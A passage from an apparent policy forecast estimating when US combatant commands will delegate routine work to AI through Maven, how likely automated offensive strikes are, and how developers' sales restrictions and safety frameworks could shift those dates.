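Combatant commands will probably hand routine tasks to AI sooner than hospitals or courts will, because they already have the platform, Maven. It took seven years to reach the first five commands, but under two years to go from five to all 11 once there was a contract. Counting those two periods from late 2026 gives a range of about late 2028 to late 2033 for the handover. The public may not learn when it happens, since much of the work is classified.

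The closest precedent for strikes is defensive. US Navy ships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically since 1980, because a person would be too slow. The need for speed rarely justifies automating an offensive strike. But a defense secretary can change policy with one memo, and a war can give a reason to do so, so a smooth adoption curve is the wrong model. The 20% is a guess, and it should be higher for anyone who expects a major war before 2031.

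All of these dates also depend on what developers are willing to sell. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limit on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. One developer's restriction delays an institution only if no rival sells a comparable model. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, and several companies added safeguards before releasing new ones. If all the leading developers held back their strongest agents, the early dates in the table would have to be counted from the release of a suitable model, even if it had worked in the laboratory long before.
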